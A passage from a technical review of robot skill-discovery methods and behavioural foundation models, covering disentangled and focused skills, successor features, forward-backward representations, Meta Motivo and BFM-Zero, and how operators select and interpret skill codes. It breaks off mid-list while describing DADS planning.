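Hu and colleagues resolve the ambiguity about axes by having the designer choose them. Their method, DUSDi, requires a state that is already divided into *factors*, such as a car's speed, steering and headlights. The code has one part for each factor, and DUSDi maximises

Σᵢ [I(Sᵢ; Zᵢ) − λ × I(S₋ᵢ; Zᵢ)],

where Sᵢ is factor i, Zᵢ is its part of the code, and S₋ᵢ is all the other factors together. The headlight part of the code should thus be easy to guess from the headlights but hard to guess from the speed and steering. The researchers set λ to 0.1, because some factors can't change alone. For example, a robot that uses a tool to move an object has to move the tool too.

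DUSDi estimates these quantities with two discriminators for each part of the code. One predicts the part from its own factor, and the other predicts it from the remaining factors. The second estimate is a lower bound on the information that DUSDi is meant to remove, so a low value may just mean that the discriminator is poor. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that an upper bound would be correct, but avoid it because it is harder to compute.

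They compared DUSDi with a version of DIAYN that had the same multi-part codes but maximised ordinary mutual information. The first environment had a point agent that moved, collected ammunition and shot at targets. The second had ten agents under one controller, and the third had a simulated household robot. A standard metric gave the following scores, averaged over three random seeds:

| Environment | Disentanglement: DUSDi | Disentanglement: DIAYN version | Repeatability: DUSDi | Repeatability: DIAYN version |
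|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point agent | 0.864 | 0.016 | 0.897 | 0.821 |
| Ten agents | 0.705 | 0.002 | 0.849 | 0.791 |
| Household robot | 0.833 | 0.017 | 0.854 | 0.752 |

The "repeatability" columns show how accurately the code predicts the states the agent visits. The DIAYN version did almost as well as DUSDi on this measure, but had practically no disentanglement. Dividing a code into parts is therefore not enough to give the parts separate effects, even when the skills are fairly repeatable.

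Disentanglement could greatly reduce how much an operator has to watch. With three parts and five possible values for each, there are 125 codes, but a guide needs only 15 entries, one for each value of each part. Hu and colleagues point out that an operator could learn them all in five trials, by setting every part to 1, then every part to 2, and so on. With ten parts, five trials could replace nearly ten million. If the effect of one part depends on the setting of another, the number of trials rises to 25.

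This assumes that the operator can see the effects of all the parts at once. The designer's factors also have to match what the operator wants to control. In the household environment, all the electric appliances formed one factor, so a part of the code that switched several appliances at the same time would still count as disentangled.

The order of values within each part remains arbitrary. The operator knows in advance which part controls the headlights, but not whether 3 means on or off. Hu and colleagues mention that this can be avoided by specifying in advance which value of the code goes with which value of the factor. That part of the code then becomes an ordinary goal with a known meaning.

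DUSDi can also work with images if another network first divides them into objects. In tests in the ten-agent environment, this approach produced results similar to those with the original factors.

### Focused skills: leaving everything else as it was

A robot can change the other factors even when a part of its code has low mutual information with them. Colaço Carr, Sun and Allen (2025), in *Focused Skill Discovery*, give the example of a robot arm beside a cup of coffee. If every gripper code knocks over the cup, no one can tell from the spill which code was running, so DUSDi's penalty for it is zero. The spill would be perfectly predictable, but an operator who knew only that this part of the code controls the gripper would not expect it.

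Colaço Carr and colleagues give each skill one or more *target variables* and penalise changes to all the others. They define a skill's *side effects* as the expected number of non-target variables that differ between its start and its end. The reward is

r = (sum of the ordinary skill rewards for the target variables) − (penalty for changes to the others).

The ordinary reward can come from VIC, DIAYN or LSD, whereas DUSDi works only with methods based on mutual information.

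The experiments tested 16 skills in each of three small grid worlds. In one, the agent collected resources among plants that it destroyed by walking over them. In another, it had to cross mud to reach a treasure and then left muddy tracks until it washed in a puddle. DUSDi's skills collected the resources but damaged plants, and collected the treasure but didn't wash afterwards. The focused skills mostly avoided unnecessary changes. After collecting an object, the agent even returned to where it had started, because its position wasn't a target variable.

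In a third world with four rooms and four tools, focused skills also made exploration more efficient. The number of different final states the agent could reach by chaining skills rose 5.3-fold over the original method for VIC, 2.7-fold for DIAYN and 3.0-fold for LSD. DUSDi did about as well, because it also learned a separate skill for each tool.

The experiment most relevant to an operator used an incomplete reward. While learning to choose among its skills, the agent was rewarded for collecting the resources and reaching a corner, but not for sparing the plants. Agents with focused skills spared the plants anyway, while agents with DUSDi's skills or ordinary ones did not. Similarly, in the mud world, agents with focused skills could not complete the task at all when those skills were trained without the side-effect penalty.

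This protection requires more advance information than IBOL does. The designer has to list the state variables, assign targets to skills and set the strength of the penalty. In the experiments, every plant was already a state variable, but a plant missing from the list would have had no protection. The penalty also compares only the first and last states, so a robot could knock over a chair and pick it up again without being penalised. It doesn't distinguish between harmful and harmless changes, except through the weights the designer chooses.

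In DUSDi and in the method of Colaço Carr and colleagues, the designer's list gives each skill a rough name, such as "changes the headlights" or "collects the wrench". The skills can be named because a person has described the world, rather than because of the training objective.

### Tests with people

No published study seems to have tested whether volunteers can predict what a discovered code will do, or whether people who name the skills independently agree. Claims that codes are interpretable rest mostly on plots and automatic scores. A useful study could show people some of the codes in action and ask them to predict the effects of the rest.

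The closest evidence comes from research on assistive robots. *Learning Latent Actions to Control Assistive Robots* (Losey, Jeon and colleagues, 2021) describes a system in which people control a seven-joint arm by setting a two-number code with a two-axis joystick. A network trained on at most 20 minutes of demonstrations turns the code and the robot's current state into movements of all the joints. In four studies, people without disabilities used the arm for tasks such as cutting tofu and assembling a dessert, and did better with the learned codes than with the alternatives. Two disabled adults who regularly use assistive devices also did the tasks faster and more accurately with the learned codes than with a standard joystick mapping.

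These results don't carry over directly to skill discovery. The codes came from demonstrations of useful movements, and users could change them at every moment in response to what the arm did. Losey and colleagues note that their codes do not always have a meaning such as "stabbing" or "cutting", but someone who sees the arm drift left can still push the joystick right. An operator who picks one code and leaves the robot to run needs a much better idea of what it will do.

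Their simulations also show that a code can be predictable without being useful. In one task, an arm had to move its tip along a wavy line. A simple linear method gave a nearly perfect straight-line relation between the code and the movement, with an R² of 0.99, but its codes had an average error of 0.90 when used to reach chosen points on the line. A network that took the robot's state into account had a slightly lower R² of 0.95 but an average error of 0.10.

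The same project suggests a remedy for arbitrary labels. Its users disagreed about what the joystick should do. One might expect "down" to make the fork stab, and another might expect it to cut. The researchers showed each user some movements, asked which joystick direction should produce them, and trained a small network to translate that person's inputs into the existing codes. To ask fewer questions, they assumed that pushing further should produce a larger movement, that opposite inputs should cancel out, and that the same input should do similar things in similar states. An engineer could use the same approach to adapt an old guide to a newly trained robot.

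### Giving skills names

So far, researchers have usually named skills themselves. In *Language-guided Skill Learning with Temporal Variational Inference* (2024), a household agent learned skills from demonstrations that a language model helped divide into segments. The researchers compared three training runs and found five skills that appeared in all of them, which they named by hand with labels such as "take from open receptacle". This suggests that some recognisable skills recur between runs, at least when language guides the learning, but it doesn't show that other people would choose the same names.

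Aktas and colleagues tested whether AI models could name what each code does. After sorting the demonstrations into codes, they generated the movement for each code in a simulated kitchen and took snapshots of it. They gave a grid of these snapshots to GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Flash, two models from 2025, and asked what the robot was doing. The best results came from GPT-4.1 with 16 snapshots, which correctly described 66% of the picking-up movements but only 16% of the putting-down movements. Gemini's scores were 31% and 9%.

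Both models tended to answer "pick" even when the robot was placing an object, although the researchers had marked the order of the images. Still images of picking up and putting down look much the same and differ mainly in their order. The same mistake could easily happen with opening and closing a drawer, and a label with the opposite meaning is worse for an operator than no label.

The test probably overstates the models' ability in one respect, since the researchers tried several camera angles and reported the best average results. The skills were also easier to describe than most discovered skills would be, because they came from demonstrations that people had given for a purpose. A robot that practises without a task may produce movements that have no ordinary name. However, models have improved a great deal since 2025, and newer ones might well do better, especially with video. *Leveraging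 Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026) instead brings human judgement into the training.

### Whether a code keeps its effect in new conditions

A code's correct name is of little use if the code does something else when the robot starts from a different place. This happens with METRA even on an open floor. A likely reason is that an agent trained from one starting point reaches the eastern side of the floor almost only under codes for east. An operator who puts it there and chooses a code for north is therefore using a combination of position and code on which the policy has had little training.

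In their paper on GenDa, the METRA extension, Park and colleagues measured the consequences by training a high-level policy to choose among fixed skills to reach random goals. When a simulated humanoid always started from the usual place, it reached 52% of the goals with METRA's skills and 83% with GenDa's. With random starting points, METRA's success rate fell to 4% and GenDa's to 68%. For a four-legged robot, METRA's rate fell from 81% to 4% and GenDa's from 78% to 35%. Random starts may also make the task harder, but that can hardly explain why METRA lost so much more than GenDa on the humanoid.

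GenDa makes codes more reliable by hiding some information from the policy. In METRA's latent space, φ mainly represents where the robot is. GenDa trains another network to produce a summary ℓ of the state that maximises

I(ℓ; s) − I(ℓ; φ(s)).

The summary ℓ should therefore keep what φ leaves out, such as the positions of the joints, and drop what φ contains. The policy receives ℓ instead of the full state, so it can't easily change its behaviour just because the robot is in another part of the floor. Camera images reconstructed from φ kept the background colour but lost the robot's pose, while those reconstructed from ℓ did the reverse.

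This also helped with unfamiliar backgrounds. When the researchers replaced the floor's usual colours with solid ones, the four-legged robot covered 81% as much ground as before, compared with 41% for a version of GenDa without the summary. With new colour gradients, the figures were 62% and 23%. But covering a lot of ground doesn't prove that each code still sends the robot in the same direction. The paper has no numerical measure of that, only plots of the humanoid's paths from different starting points, which look much more consistent than METRA's.

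Hiding the robot's position also limits what a code can mean. "Walk east" is the same behaviour everywhere, but "go to the kitchen" requires the robot to walk east from one room and west from another. A policy without access to the robot's position can reliably learn only the first kind of skill. To judge whether a code is repeatable, an operator needs to know whether it should produce the same movement or lead to the same place.

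Varying the conditions during training may help to keep codes reliable when the robot's body or the ground changes. In the IBOL experiments, the four-legged robot D'Kitty practised with friction, terrain and joint behaviour that varied randomly from episode to episode. IBOL's codes still carried more information about the robot's final position than the other methods' codes did. The test covered only the kinds of variation that the robot had practised with, so an operator would have to check the codes again before using the robot in other conditions.

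## Selecting a code by reward, goal, demonstration or instruction

An operator doesn't need to know what any code does if a computer can work out the right one for a task from a reward, a goal state, a recording of a movement or a sentence. The calculation can take only seconds and doesn't change the robot's networks. Most behavioural foundation models, the pretrained controllers that work this way, build on *successor features*.

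### Successor features and VISR

Suppose a designer describes each step of a robot's behaviour by two features, the distance covered and the energy used. A skill's successor features are the discounted totals of these features that the robot can expect if it follows the skill from now on. An operator can choose a skill for a new task without further training by weighting each skill's totals and comparing the sums. Say running has totals of 10 for distance and 8 for energy, and walking has 6 and 2. If only distance matters, the weights are (1, 0), and running scores 10 to walking's 6. If energy counts equally against distance, the weights are (1, −1), and walking scores 4 to running's 2.

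In symbols, if the reward is a weighted sum of features, r(s) = φ(s) · w, then

Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w,

where Q(s, a) is the discounted reward the robot can expect after taking action a in state s, and ψ(s, a) is its successor features. An operator who can't state the weights can score some example states instead, and linear regression finds the weights that best fit the scores.

Someone still has to supply the features. Hansen, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Fast Task Inference with Variational Intrinsic Successor Features*, get them from skill discovery. Their method, VISR, trains a discriminator much as DIAYN does, but restricts its form so that, apart from a constant,

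ln q(z | s) = φ(s) · z,

where φ(s) and z both have length 1. The skill with code z therefore practises a task with the reward φ(s) · z, which makes the code the same thing as a list of weights. When a real reward arrives, regression gives w, and the computer sets z to w.

An agent practised each of 57 Atari games for 250 million steps without seeing the score, and then had up to 100,000 steps with the score. Its code was chosen either by regression or by picking the best code tried, using the same trial episodes for both. On a scale where random play is 0 and a human is 100, regression averaged 109 and picking the best code averaged 64. Regression did better in 41 games. But a few very high scores account for most of these averages, and the medians were only 9 and 3.5.

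*APS* (2021), which introduced the skill method of that name, attributes VISR's limits to inefficient exploration. Even with better exploration, regression will return a poor code if a game's score is not close to a weighted sum of the learned features.

### Hilbert representations

METRA learns its map of the states while the robot explores. In *Foundation Policies with Hilbert Representations*, Park, Kreiman and Levine (2024) learn a similar map from existing recordings, which don't have to show skilled behaviour. Their method, HILP, trains the map φ so that the straight-line distance between φ(s) and φ(g) matches the temporal distance from state s to state g. It then trains a policy on the same recordings to move through the map in whatever direction the code gives.

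For a goal g, the operator can use the direction from φ(s) to φ(g) as the code, as in METRA. If the task is given as a reward instead, the operator can find the code by regression, as in VISR.

Park and colleagues prove that heading straight for the goal in the map is the fastest route if the map is accurate enough. This condition is very strict, because even if the policy moved through the map perfectly, the error in every distance would have to be less than a quarter of a step. Some environments have no exact map. In a ring of four rooms, for example, neighbours are one step apart and opposite rooms are two, but a square with sides of 1 has diagonals of only 1.41. Like METRA's map, this one can't represent a door that opens only one way.

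Errors like these matter in mazes, where the straight line in the map may lead into a wall. In the two largest mazes tested, a simulated ant scored 21 and 22 out of 100. The researchers then added a search that picked a recorded state about halfway to the goal, then one about halfway to that state, and so on. When the ant used the nearest of these states as its target, the scores rose to 59 and 51.

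### Forward-backward representations

HILP's designers decided in advance that the number of steps between states matters most. Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, instead train two networks to keep whatever helps predict where the robot will spend its time. The forward network, F, takes a state, an action and a code, and summarises where the robot will go if it takes that action and then follows the policy for that code. The backward network, B, takes a state and summarises how the robot can reach it. Both summaries and the code are lists of d numbers.

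Training adjusts the two networks until

F(s, a, z) · B(s′) ≈ (share of future time in s′) / (share of the training data in s′),

where the shares of future time are discounted. No reward is involved. The computer draws a random code and a recorded step, and checks the forecast made before the step against the forecast made after it. The earlier forecast should equal the robot's present state plus the discounted later forecast, and the computer changes F and B to reduce any mismatch.

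When an operator supplies a reward r, its code is an average over the training data:

z = average of r(s) B(s).

At each state the robot takes the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a, z) = F(s, a, z) · z.

The robot's expected reward is the sum, over all states, of the share of future time it spends in each state multiplied by the reward there. If F · B is exact, we can replace each share of future time with F · B multiplied by the state's share of the data. F is the same in every term, so we can take it outside the sum, leaving the average of r(s) B(s) over the data, which is z. The score F · z is therefore the expected reward of the policy for z. Since the policy always takes the action that scores highest on its own correct forecast, no change to its actions can improve it, and it is optimal for r.

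Other requests use the same networks. The code for reaching a state g is B(g). To reach g while avoiding a forbidden state h, the operator can use B(g) − λB(h), where λ sets how strongly to avoid h. The code B(g₁) + B(g₂) sends the robot to whichever of the two goals is closer. Touati and Ollivier tried such requests in mazes and in the game Ms. Pac-Man, and the agent carried them out without separate training on them. To imitate a demonstration, later work uses the average of B over the recorded states as the code.

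Forward-backward (FB) training offers an operator the same kind of control as skill discovery, although it doesn't maximise mutual information and has no discriminator to predict the code. It also avoids listing the optimal policies one by one. In the earlier example with 10 states, 4 actions and over a million vertices, a code of 40 numbers would be enough for an exact FB representation, which includes an optimal policy for every reward.

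### A house with three rooms

Suppose a robot starts in the hall of a small house. It chooses once between the kitchen and the bedroom, and then stays in the room it chose. With γ at ⅔, it spends a third of its discounted time in the hall and two thirds in the other room. The training data contain the three rooms equally often, and B describes each with two numbers:

| Room | B |
|---|---|
| Kitchen | (1, 0) |
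| Bedroom | (0, 1) |
| Hall | (0.5, 0.5) |

For the action of going to the kitchen, F is (2, 0). Its products with the three values of B are 2, 0 and 1. Multiplying each by ⅓, the room's share of the data, gives ⅔ of the time in the kitchen, none in the bedroom and ⅓ in the hall, which is correct. For going to the bedroom, F is (0, 2). F normally also depends on z, because later choices affect where the robot ends up, but here there are no later choices.

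If the operator gives a reward of 3 for being in the kitchen and nothing elsewhere, the code is ⅓ × 3 × (1, 0) = (1, 0). Going to the kitchen scores (2, 0) · (1, 0) = 2 and going to the bedroom scores 0, so the robot goes to the kitchen. If the operator then adds a reward of 6 for the bedroom, the code becomes (1, 2). The kitchen still scores 2 but the bedroom now scores 4, so the robot goes to the bedroom.

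Suppose training had instead given the kitchen and the bedroom the same B, (1, 0), and the hall (0, 1). A reward of 3 for the kitchen alone or the bedroom alone gives the code (1, 0). A reward of 3 for the kitchen and −3 for the bedroom gives (0, 0), the same code as no reward at all. F can't distinguish the two rooms either, because its product with B is the same for both. The closest F can get is (1, 1) for either action, which predicts a third of the time in each room wherever the robot goes, so the two actions have equal scores under every code.

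If two states have the same B, no reward can produce a code that distinguishes them. If the kitchen and bedroom have the same B, for example, the robot might go to the bedroom even when the operator has written a clear reward for the kitchen. Touati and Ollivier describe a broader version of this problem, in which the method treats any reward uncorrelated with B as zero.

### How much a short code leaves out

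Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, prove that an exact representation of a finite environment needs at least as many numbers as the environment has state-action pairs. With fewer, the error in the predicted score is arbitrarily large for some rewards. A robot with continuous joint angles has infinitely many states, so some loss is inevitable. The large errors are a worst case and may occur only for rewards that nobody wants, but an operator can't tell from the theorem whether their own reward is affected.

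Short codes tend to keep long-range differences and blur small ones. When Touati and Ollivier used a code of 25 numbers in a maze, the agent often stopped right next to its goal, although about 100 numbers were enough to navigate Ms. Pac-Man from screen images. METRA has a similar bias towards long journeys over small movements.

Two ways of writing the same task can also give different codes. An operator might give a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, or 0 for success and −1 otherwise. Adding the same amount to every reward shouldn't affect what the robot does, but it moves the code by that amount times the average of B. In the house example, adding 3 to every room changes the kitchen code from (1, 0) to (2.5, 1.5). The scores become 5 and 3, so the robot still goes to the kitchen. But trained networks are only approximately right. Zheng and colleagues found a small mismatch of this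 kind even in an environment with three states and three actions. An operator could try both versions and check that the behaviour is the same.

The average also covers only the sampled states. If a sample of 10,000 states contains no broken cups, a penalty for breaking cups doesn't change the code.

### Meta Motivo

Preparing for every reward is especially hard with a humanoid body, because most of its possible movements end in a fall. In *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) use recordings of people to steer training towards movements that someone might want. The recordings are 8,902 motion-capture clips, about 29 hours in all, with no labels or record of the forces involved. Their model, Meta Motivo, controls a simulated humanoid through 69 numbers at each step.

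The researchers give each clip a code by averaging B over its frames. They then add a discriminator that, unlike DIAYN's, takes a state and a code and estimates whether the pair came from a clip or from the robot. They still train the policy to achieve a high F · z, but add a bonus when the discriminator classifies the robot's movements as a clip's. During practice, some codes come from clips, some from states the robot has visited and some from random draws.

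The tests covered 45 rewards, 50 target poses and 990 clips that the model had not trained on. The last column of the table gives the best results from algorithms that trained separately on each reward, pose or clip.

| Test | Meta Motivo, 25 million parameters | Larger version, 288 million | Trained for each task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average total reward | 152 | 180 | 250 |
| Poses reached | 48% | 66% | 98% |
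| Unfamiliar clips followed | 83% | 84% | 94% |

Choosing a code clearly performs worse than training a policy for each task, particularly for poses. But when 50 people watched videos of the smaller version of Meta Motivo and of policies trained for each reward, they judged that both did what was asked about equally often. They found Meta Motivo more human-like in 83% of the reward tasks and the specially trained policies more human-like in 4%. The rewards didn't measure how human-like the movement was, so training on them alone didn't encourage it, whereas Meta Motivo had also learned from clips of human movement.

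The clips also limit the model. It does badly on movements near the ground, which have few good examples in the data, and sometimes falls or stands in unnatural ways. Its only input is the state of its own body, so it can't handle objects or find its way around a room, whatever reward the operator writes.

### BFM-Zero on a real robot

In *BFM-Zero*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) applied the same approach to the Unitree G1, a real humanoid robot with 29 joints. They trained the policy in simulation using 40 recordings of human movement, each several minutes long. To prepare it for the real world, they varied the friction and the weight of the robot's parts, pushed the robot and added noise to its sensors. The policy received only current and recent measurements that the real robot can make, while the networks that evaluated it during training received the full simulated state. They also penalised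 movements that could damage the hardware.

These changes made BFM-Zero 2.5% worse at following movements, 10.7% worse at reaching poses and 25.9% worse at earning rewards than an idealised version with full information and no variation. Moving it to a different simulator changed its results by less than 7%.

On the real robot, a single model followed walking, dancing and fighting movements and moved smoothly between target poses. When a target pose was impossible, the robot settled into a similar one. The model also responded to rewards for speed, arm height and pelvis height, and adding the rewards for raised arms and for walking backwards made the robot do both. After the researchers kicked the robot or pulled it to the ground, it recovered and returned to its pose. These demonstrations show that the approach can work outside simulation, but Li and colleagues present them as qualitative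 and give no success rates, so an operator can't tell how often a request would fail.

The reward tests also revealed a problem with repeatability. The computer estimates the code from a random sample of the training data, so repeating the calculation gives a slightly different code. In simulation, one movement reward gave fairly consistent results, but another occasionally gave very poor ones. On the real robot, a single arm-raising reward produced several different behaviours. The paper presents this as a useful variety of solutions, but it would probably be a drawback for an operator who needs the same behaviour each time. Saving a code and reusing it would solve that problem.

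### Whether BFM-Zero's codes are interpretable

Li and colleagues call BFM-Zero's latent space interpretable for two reasons. First, codes for similar styles of movement form clusters when plotted with t-SNE, a technique that draws points with many coordinates in two or three dimensions while trying to keep close neighbours together. Second, when the researchers interpolated between two codes, the code halfway between them made the robot perform a sensible intermediate movement.

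The t-SNE maps are weak evidence that a person could read the codes. The researchers computed the codes from known movements, and a network that produces similar outputs for similar inputs will tend to place similar movements together. The labels also come from the movements, and someone who saw only the numbers in a code would not learn from the map what any of them controls. t-SNE can also exaggerate the separation between clusters, and the distances between clusters often mean little.

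Interpolation is better evidence, because it tests the robot on a code that the researchers didn't compute from a movement. It supports smoothness, at least between the pairs they tried, but doesn't test disentanglement or nameability. The paper doesn't report how often a halfway code works, and many pairs may not have a sensible midpoint. For example, if one movement passes a pillar on the left and the other passes it on the right, the midpoint leads into the pillar.

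A stronger argument that codes are interpretable is that each one corresponds to a reward, which is a weighted sum of the features B has learned. A computer could therefore take an unfamiliar code, calculate its reward for thousands of recorded poses, and show the operator the highest-scoring ones. These poses would show what the policy was trained to achieve under that code, though the robot might not achieve it. Discriminator-based skills allow something similar, since the discriminator can pick out the states most typical of a code.

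### Simpler ways to learn the features

In FB training, F predicts what the policy will do, but F also defines the policy, so each change to one alters the target for the other. Zheng and colleagues show that the standard proof of convergence therefore doesn't apply. In their three-state environment, FB still had small but persistent errors after 100,000 updates.

*One-step FB* removes the loop. F predicts where the robot would go if it chose one action and then behaved as in the recordings. This target stays fixed, and in the small environment the errors almost vanished. The resulting policy is only one step of improvement over the recorded behaviour, which may be too little for tasks that need a long plan. Even so, it scored 645 on a four-legged robot's tasks, compared with 246 for ordinary FB. On a walker's tasks it scored slightly lower than ordinary FB, 379 against 400.

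The same experiments are a reason to be careful about rankings. Park and colleagues had found HILP better overall than FB at earning rewards, but FB beat HILP by 271 to 116 on the half-cheetah when Zheng and colleagues wrote their own versions of both. Zheng and colleagues rewrote the methods because earlier papers had reported inconsistent results on the same benchmarks.

Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues (2026), in *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction Is a Strong Baseline for Behavioral Foundation Models*, go further and learn the features without a policy. Their method, RLDP, trains a network to turn each state into a list of numbers, its features, and to predict the lists for the next few states from the current list and the robot's actions. The network could predict perfectly by giving every state the same list, but the features would then be useless for telling states apart. The usual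 safeguards kept the lists from becoming identical, but the lists still grew more alike. RLDP therefore adds a penalty that pushes the features to vary independently. It then uses these features, held fixed, in place of B and trains only F and the policy.

With the same number of features, RLDP scored higher than FB at making a four-legged robot jump (733 against 567) but lower at making a walker flip (493 against 977). On Meta Motivo's 45 rewards, it was broadly competitive with more complicated methods. It did best when the data covered only a narrow range of behaviour, beating the alternatives in five of six tasks. A likely reason is that FB and similar methods must predict the results of actions that are not in the data, whereas RLDP's features depend only on recorded steps.

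Jajoo and colleagues stress that all these models can guarantee good policies only for rewards that are weighted sums of their features. Simpler training makes useful features easier to obtain, but the operator's reward must still be such a sum.

### From a sentence to a code

Most people would rather type "do a cartwheel" than score thousands of poses. Sikchi, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLZero*, connect text to a behavioural foundation model without collecting any descriptions of the robot's movements. Their method has three steps:

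1. *Imagine.* A video model turns the instruction into a short sequence of images.
2. *Project.* For each image, a second model finds the most similar one in the robot's own recordings. The computer looks up the joint angles and velocities that go with it.
3. *Imitate.* A formula gives the code whose policy should visit these states about as often as they appear in the sequence.

The operator doesn't write a reward, and the robot doesn't train on the instruction. The last two steps also work if an ordinary video of a person or another robot replaces the imagined video.

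Each step can introduce errors. The video model may misunderstand the instruction or produce images of movements that the robot's body can't make. The search returns the closest recorded image even if it is a poor match. If the robot has never done a cartwheel, for example, the nearest match might be a fall. Two images can also look alike while the robot is moving in opposite directions, so the researchers compare short runs of images, usually with three earlier frames, to include some information about speed.

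Even if every match is good, the retrieved states may come from different recordings, and the robot may have no way to get from one to the next. The final step then finds the nearest behaviour the robot can perform. This step also matches how often states occur and ignores their order. Sitting down and standing up pass through many of the same poses, so only the velocities distinguish them.

Sikchi and colleagues chose imitation over training the robot on a vision-language model's scores for how well its behaviour fits the text. One reason is that a robot trained on those scores may find a movement that scores well without doing what the person meant. A fixed sequence of images leaves less room for this. The operator can also check the imagined video and the matched images for mistakes before the robot moves.

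### A wrong request takes effect at once

With these methods, the operator's main difficulty shifts from understanding the codes to specifying the desired behaviour, and a mistake in the specification immediately selects the wrong code. Suppose someone wants a humanoid to sit and rewards it for having its pelvis close to the ground. Squatting and lying down also satisfy this reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer would train on the reward for hours and would probably check the results before using the robot. With a behavioural foundation model, anyone who can write the reward can run the resulting behaviour within seconds, so the robot could lie down before they notice the mistake.

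Every kind of request leaves part of the behaviour unspecified. A goal state doesn't specify how to reach it or what to avoid on the way. A demonstration contains details that the person may not have intended, such as a slight limp, and the robot can't distinguish them from the behaviour the person meant to show. Text is easy to write, but the video model has to fill in nearly all the details.

The learned behaviours provide some protection, because a policy trained on human-like movement is less likely to satisfy a reward with a bizarre contortion than one trained on the reward from scratch. People who watched Meta Motivo's movements noticed the difference. But this protection depends on the quality of the recordings, and a natural movement can still be the wrong one.

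A correct reward can also produce the wrong behaviour if the features can't express part of it. After finding the code, the computer could calculate how closely a weighted sum of the features fits the requested reward on recorded states. If the fit is poor, it could warn the operator to ask for something else. A good fit wouldn't prove that the robot can do the task, but the check takes little computation and would catch the kitchen-and-bedroom problem.

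A mistake in the reward takes effect at once, but it can also be corrected quickly. Tirinzoni and colleagues report that Meta Motivo takes about 12 seconds to respond to a new reward: 7 to score a sample of states, 3 to compute the code and 2 to run the behaviour in simulation. An operator who sees the humanoid lie down can add a reward for an upright back and try again. The old code still works because the network hasn't changed. A planning method with a perfect simulator earned about 18% more reward but needed at least half an hour for each ten-second episode.

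The ease of revising a request is a strong argument for these methods when the operator can watch the result in simulation first, or when a failed attempt does no harm. The argument is much weaker if the first attempt breaks something or the operator doesn't notice that the behaviour is wrong. Revision also depends on the operator knowing what was wrong with the request. When Li and colleagues attached a 4 kg weight to the G1's torso, the code for standing on one leg made the robot hit something within five seconds. Rewriting the goal wouldn't have helped, since the pose was already correct. They instead tested variations of the code in simulation, and the real robot balanced for over 15 seconds with the best one.

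## Selecting a code by trial, search or planning

Li and colleagues had to search for a better code when a 4 kg weight upset the balance of a robot running BFM-Zero, because the formula for turning a reward into a code doesn't account for extra weight. Operators may also need to search when they use DIAYN, which has no such formula, or when a request involves something a formula can't express, such as the position of a door when the model's features describe only the robot's own body. They can try codes on the robot, in a simulator or in a learned model of what each code does.

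### Trying codes and keeping the best

The simplest method is to run several skills and keep the best one. Eysenbach and colleagues chose by task reward, and the URLB benchmark gives skill methods 4,000 steps to make this choice. A person could also watch the skills and choose one, which Eysenbach and colleagues suggest might be an efficient way for a robot to learn people's preferences.

If a fraction p of the codes is suitable and the operator draws codes at random, finding a suitable one takes 1/p trials on average. With 2% suitable, that is 50 trials, or just over eight minutes at ten seconds each. The chance of success within 50 trials is only 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, and a 95% chance requires 149 trials. If the list of codes is short, the operator can reduce the average by not repeating any. With 2 suitable codes among 100, it falls to about 34 trials.

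Each further requirement multiplies the number of trials needed. If 2% of codes make a robot walk at the right speed and, independently, 2% keep its arms raised, only 0.04% do both. Finding one would take 2,500 trials on average, or nearly seven hours.

A single trial can also be misleading, because skills act partly at random. Suppose the suitable 2% of codes always succeed and the others succeed by luck 5% of the time. A code that has succeeded once then has only a 29% chance of being suitable. A second success raises this to 89%.

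The best available code may still perform poorly. Eysenbach and colleagues used the discriminator to find the half-cheetah skill most likely to have produced a given movement. The cheetah copied standing upright, flipping and falling on its face, but not a handstand. This method returns a code even when no skill fits, so the operator needs a minimum standard as well as a ranking.

### A second policy that switches codes

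Some tasks need several skills in turn. Eysenbach and colleagues trained a second policy, a *meta-controller*, to choose which skill to run for the next k steps. The skills stay fixed, and only the meta-controller learns from the task's reward. With k at 100, an episode of 1,000 steps needs ten decisions instead of a thousand, which makes it much easier to learn from rare rewards.

In one test, the half-cheetah had to clear hurdles 25 cm high and 3 metres apart, and the meta-controller chose a skill every 10 steps. In another, the ant had to visit five waypoints in order around a 4-metre square, and the meta-controller chose a skill every 100 steps. The meta-controller did better on both tasks than three algorithms that learned without skills.

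Switching between skills can also produce behaviours that no single skill produces. The DIAYN ant had no skill for walking in a straight line, but a meta-controller could approximate a straight path by alternating left and right curves.

The range of skills still limits what a meta-controller can do. *GenDa*'s tests also used a meta-controller, and Park and colleagues found that METRA's skills mostly failed when the robot started from an unfamiliar place. *Learning Transferable Skills using Goal-Conditioned Bisimulation* (2026) tested meta-controllers on layouts absent from the skills' training data. HILP's skills transferred better when they were learned from clumsier but more varied recordings than from recordings of near-optimal behaviour.

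A meta-controller is another policy that chooses the codes. The operator supplies a reward and may never learn what any code does. This approach loses part of the original advantage because the meta-controller needs training for each new task, even though the skills don't.

### DADS: predicting what each code will do

Sharma, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills*, replace this extra training with planning. Their method, DADS, learns skills whose effects are easy to predict. It maximises

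I(s′; z | s) = H(s′ | s) − H(s′ | s, z),

where s is the current state and s′ the next one. The first term is large if the robot can move in many different ways from its current state. The second is small if the code largely determines which way it moves.

DIAYN's discriminator guesses the code from the state. DADS instead trains a network q(s′ | s, z) to predict the next state from the current state and the code. The policy's reward is

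r = ln [q(s′ | s, z) / Σᵢ q(s′ | s, zᵢ)] + ln L,

where the sum runs over L codes, either all of them or a random sample. Suppose there are four codes, and the network gives the robot's actual next state a probability of 0.8 under the running code and 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05 under the others. The reward is ln 0.8 + ln 4, or 1.16. If all four codes give it the same probability, the reward is 0, however predictable the movement was.

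The sum approximates a quantity that is too hard to compute, so this objective, unlike DIAYN's, is not guaranteed to be a lower bound on the mutual information. In practice it still produced stable skills. The half-cheetah learned to run in both directions with several gaits, and a simulated humanoid learned to walk in different directions. But the objective gave the half-cheetah less incentive to flip, because landings are hard to predict. DADS therefore gives an operator more dependable skills, but may leave out some of the more acrobatic ones.

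To carry out a task, a planner uses the prediction network to try codes without moving the robot:

1. It draws random sequences of codes around its current best guess.
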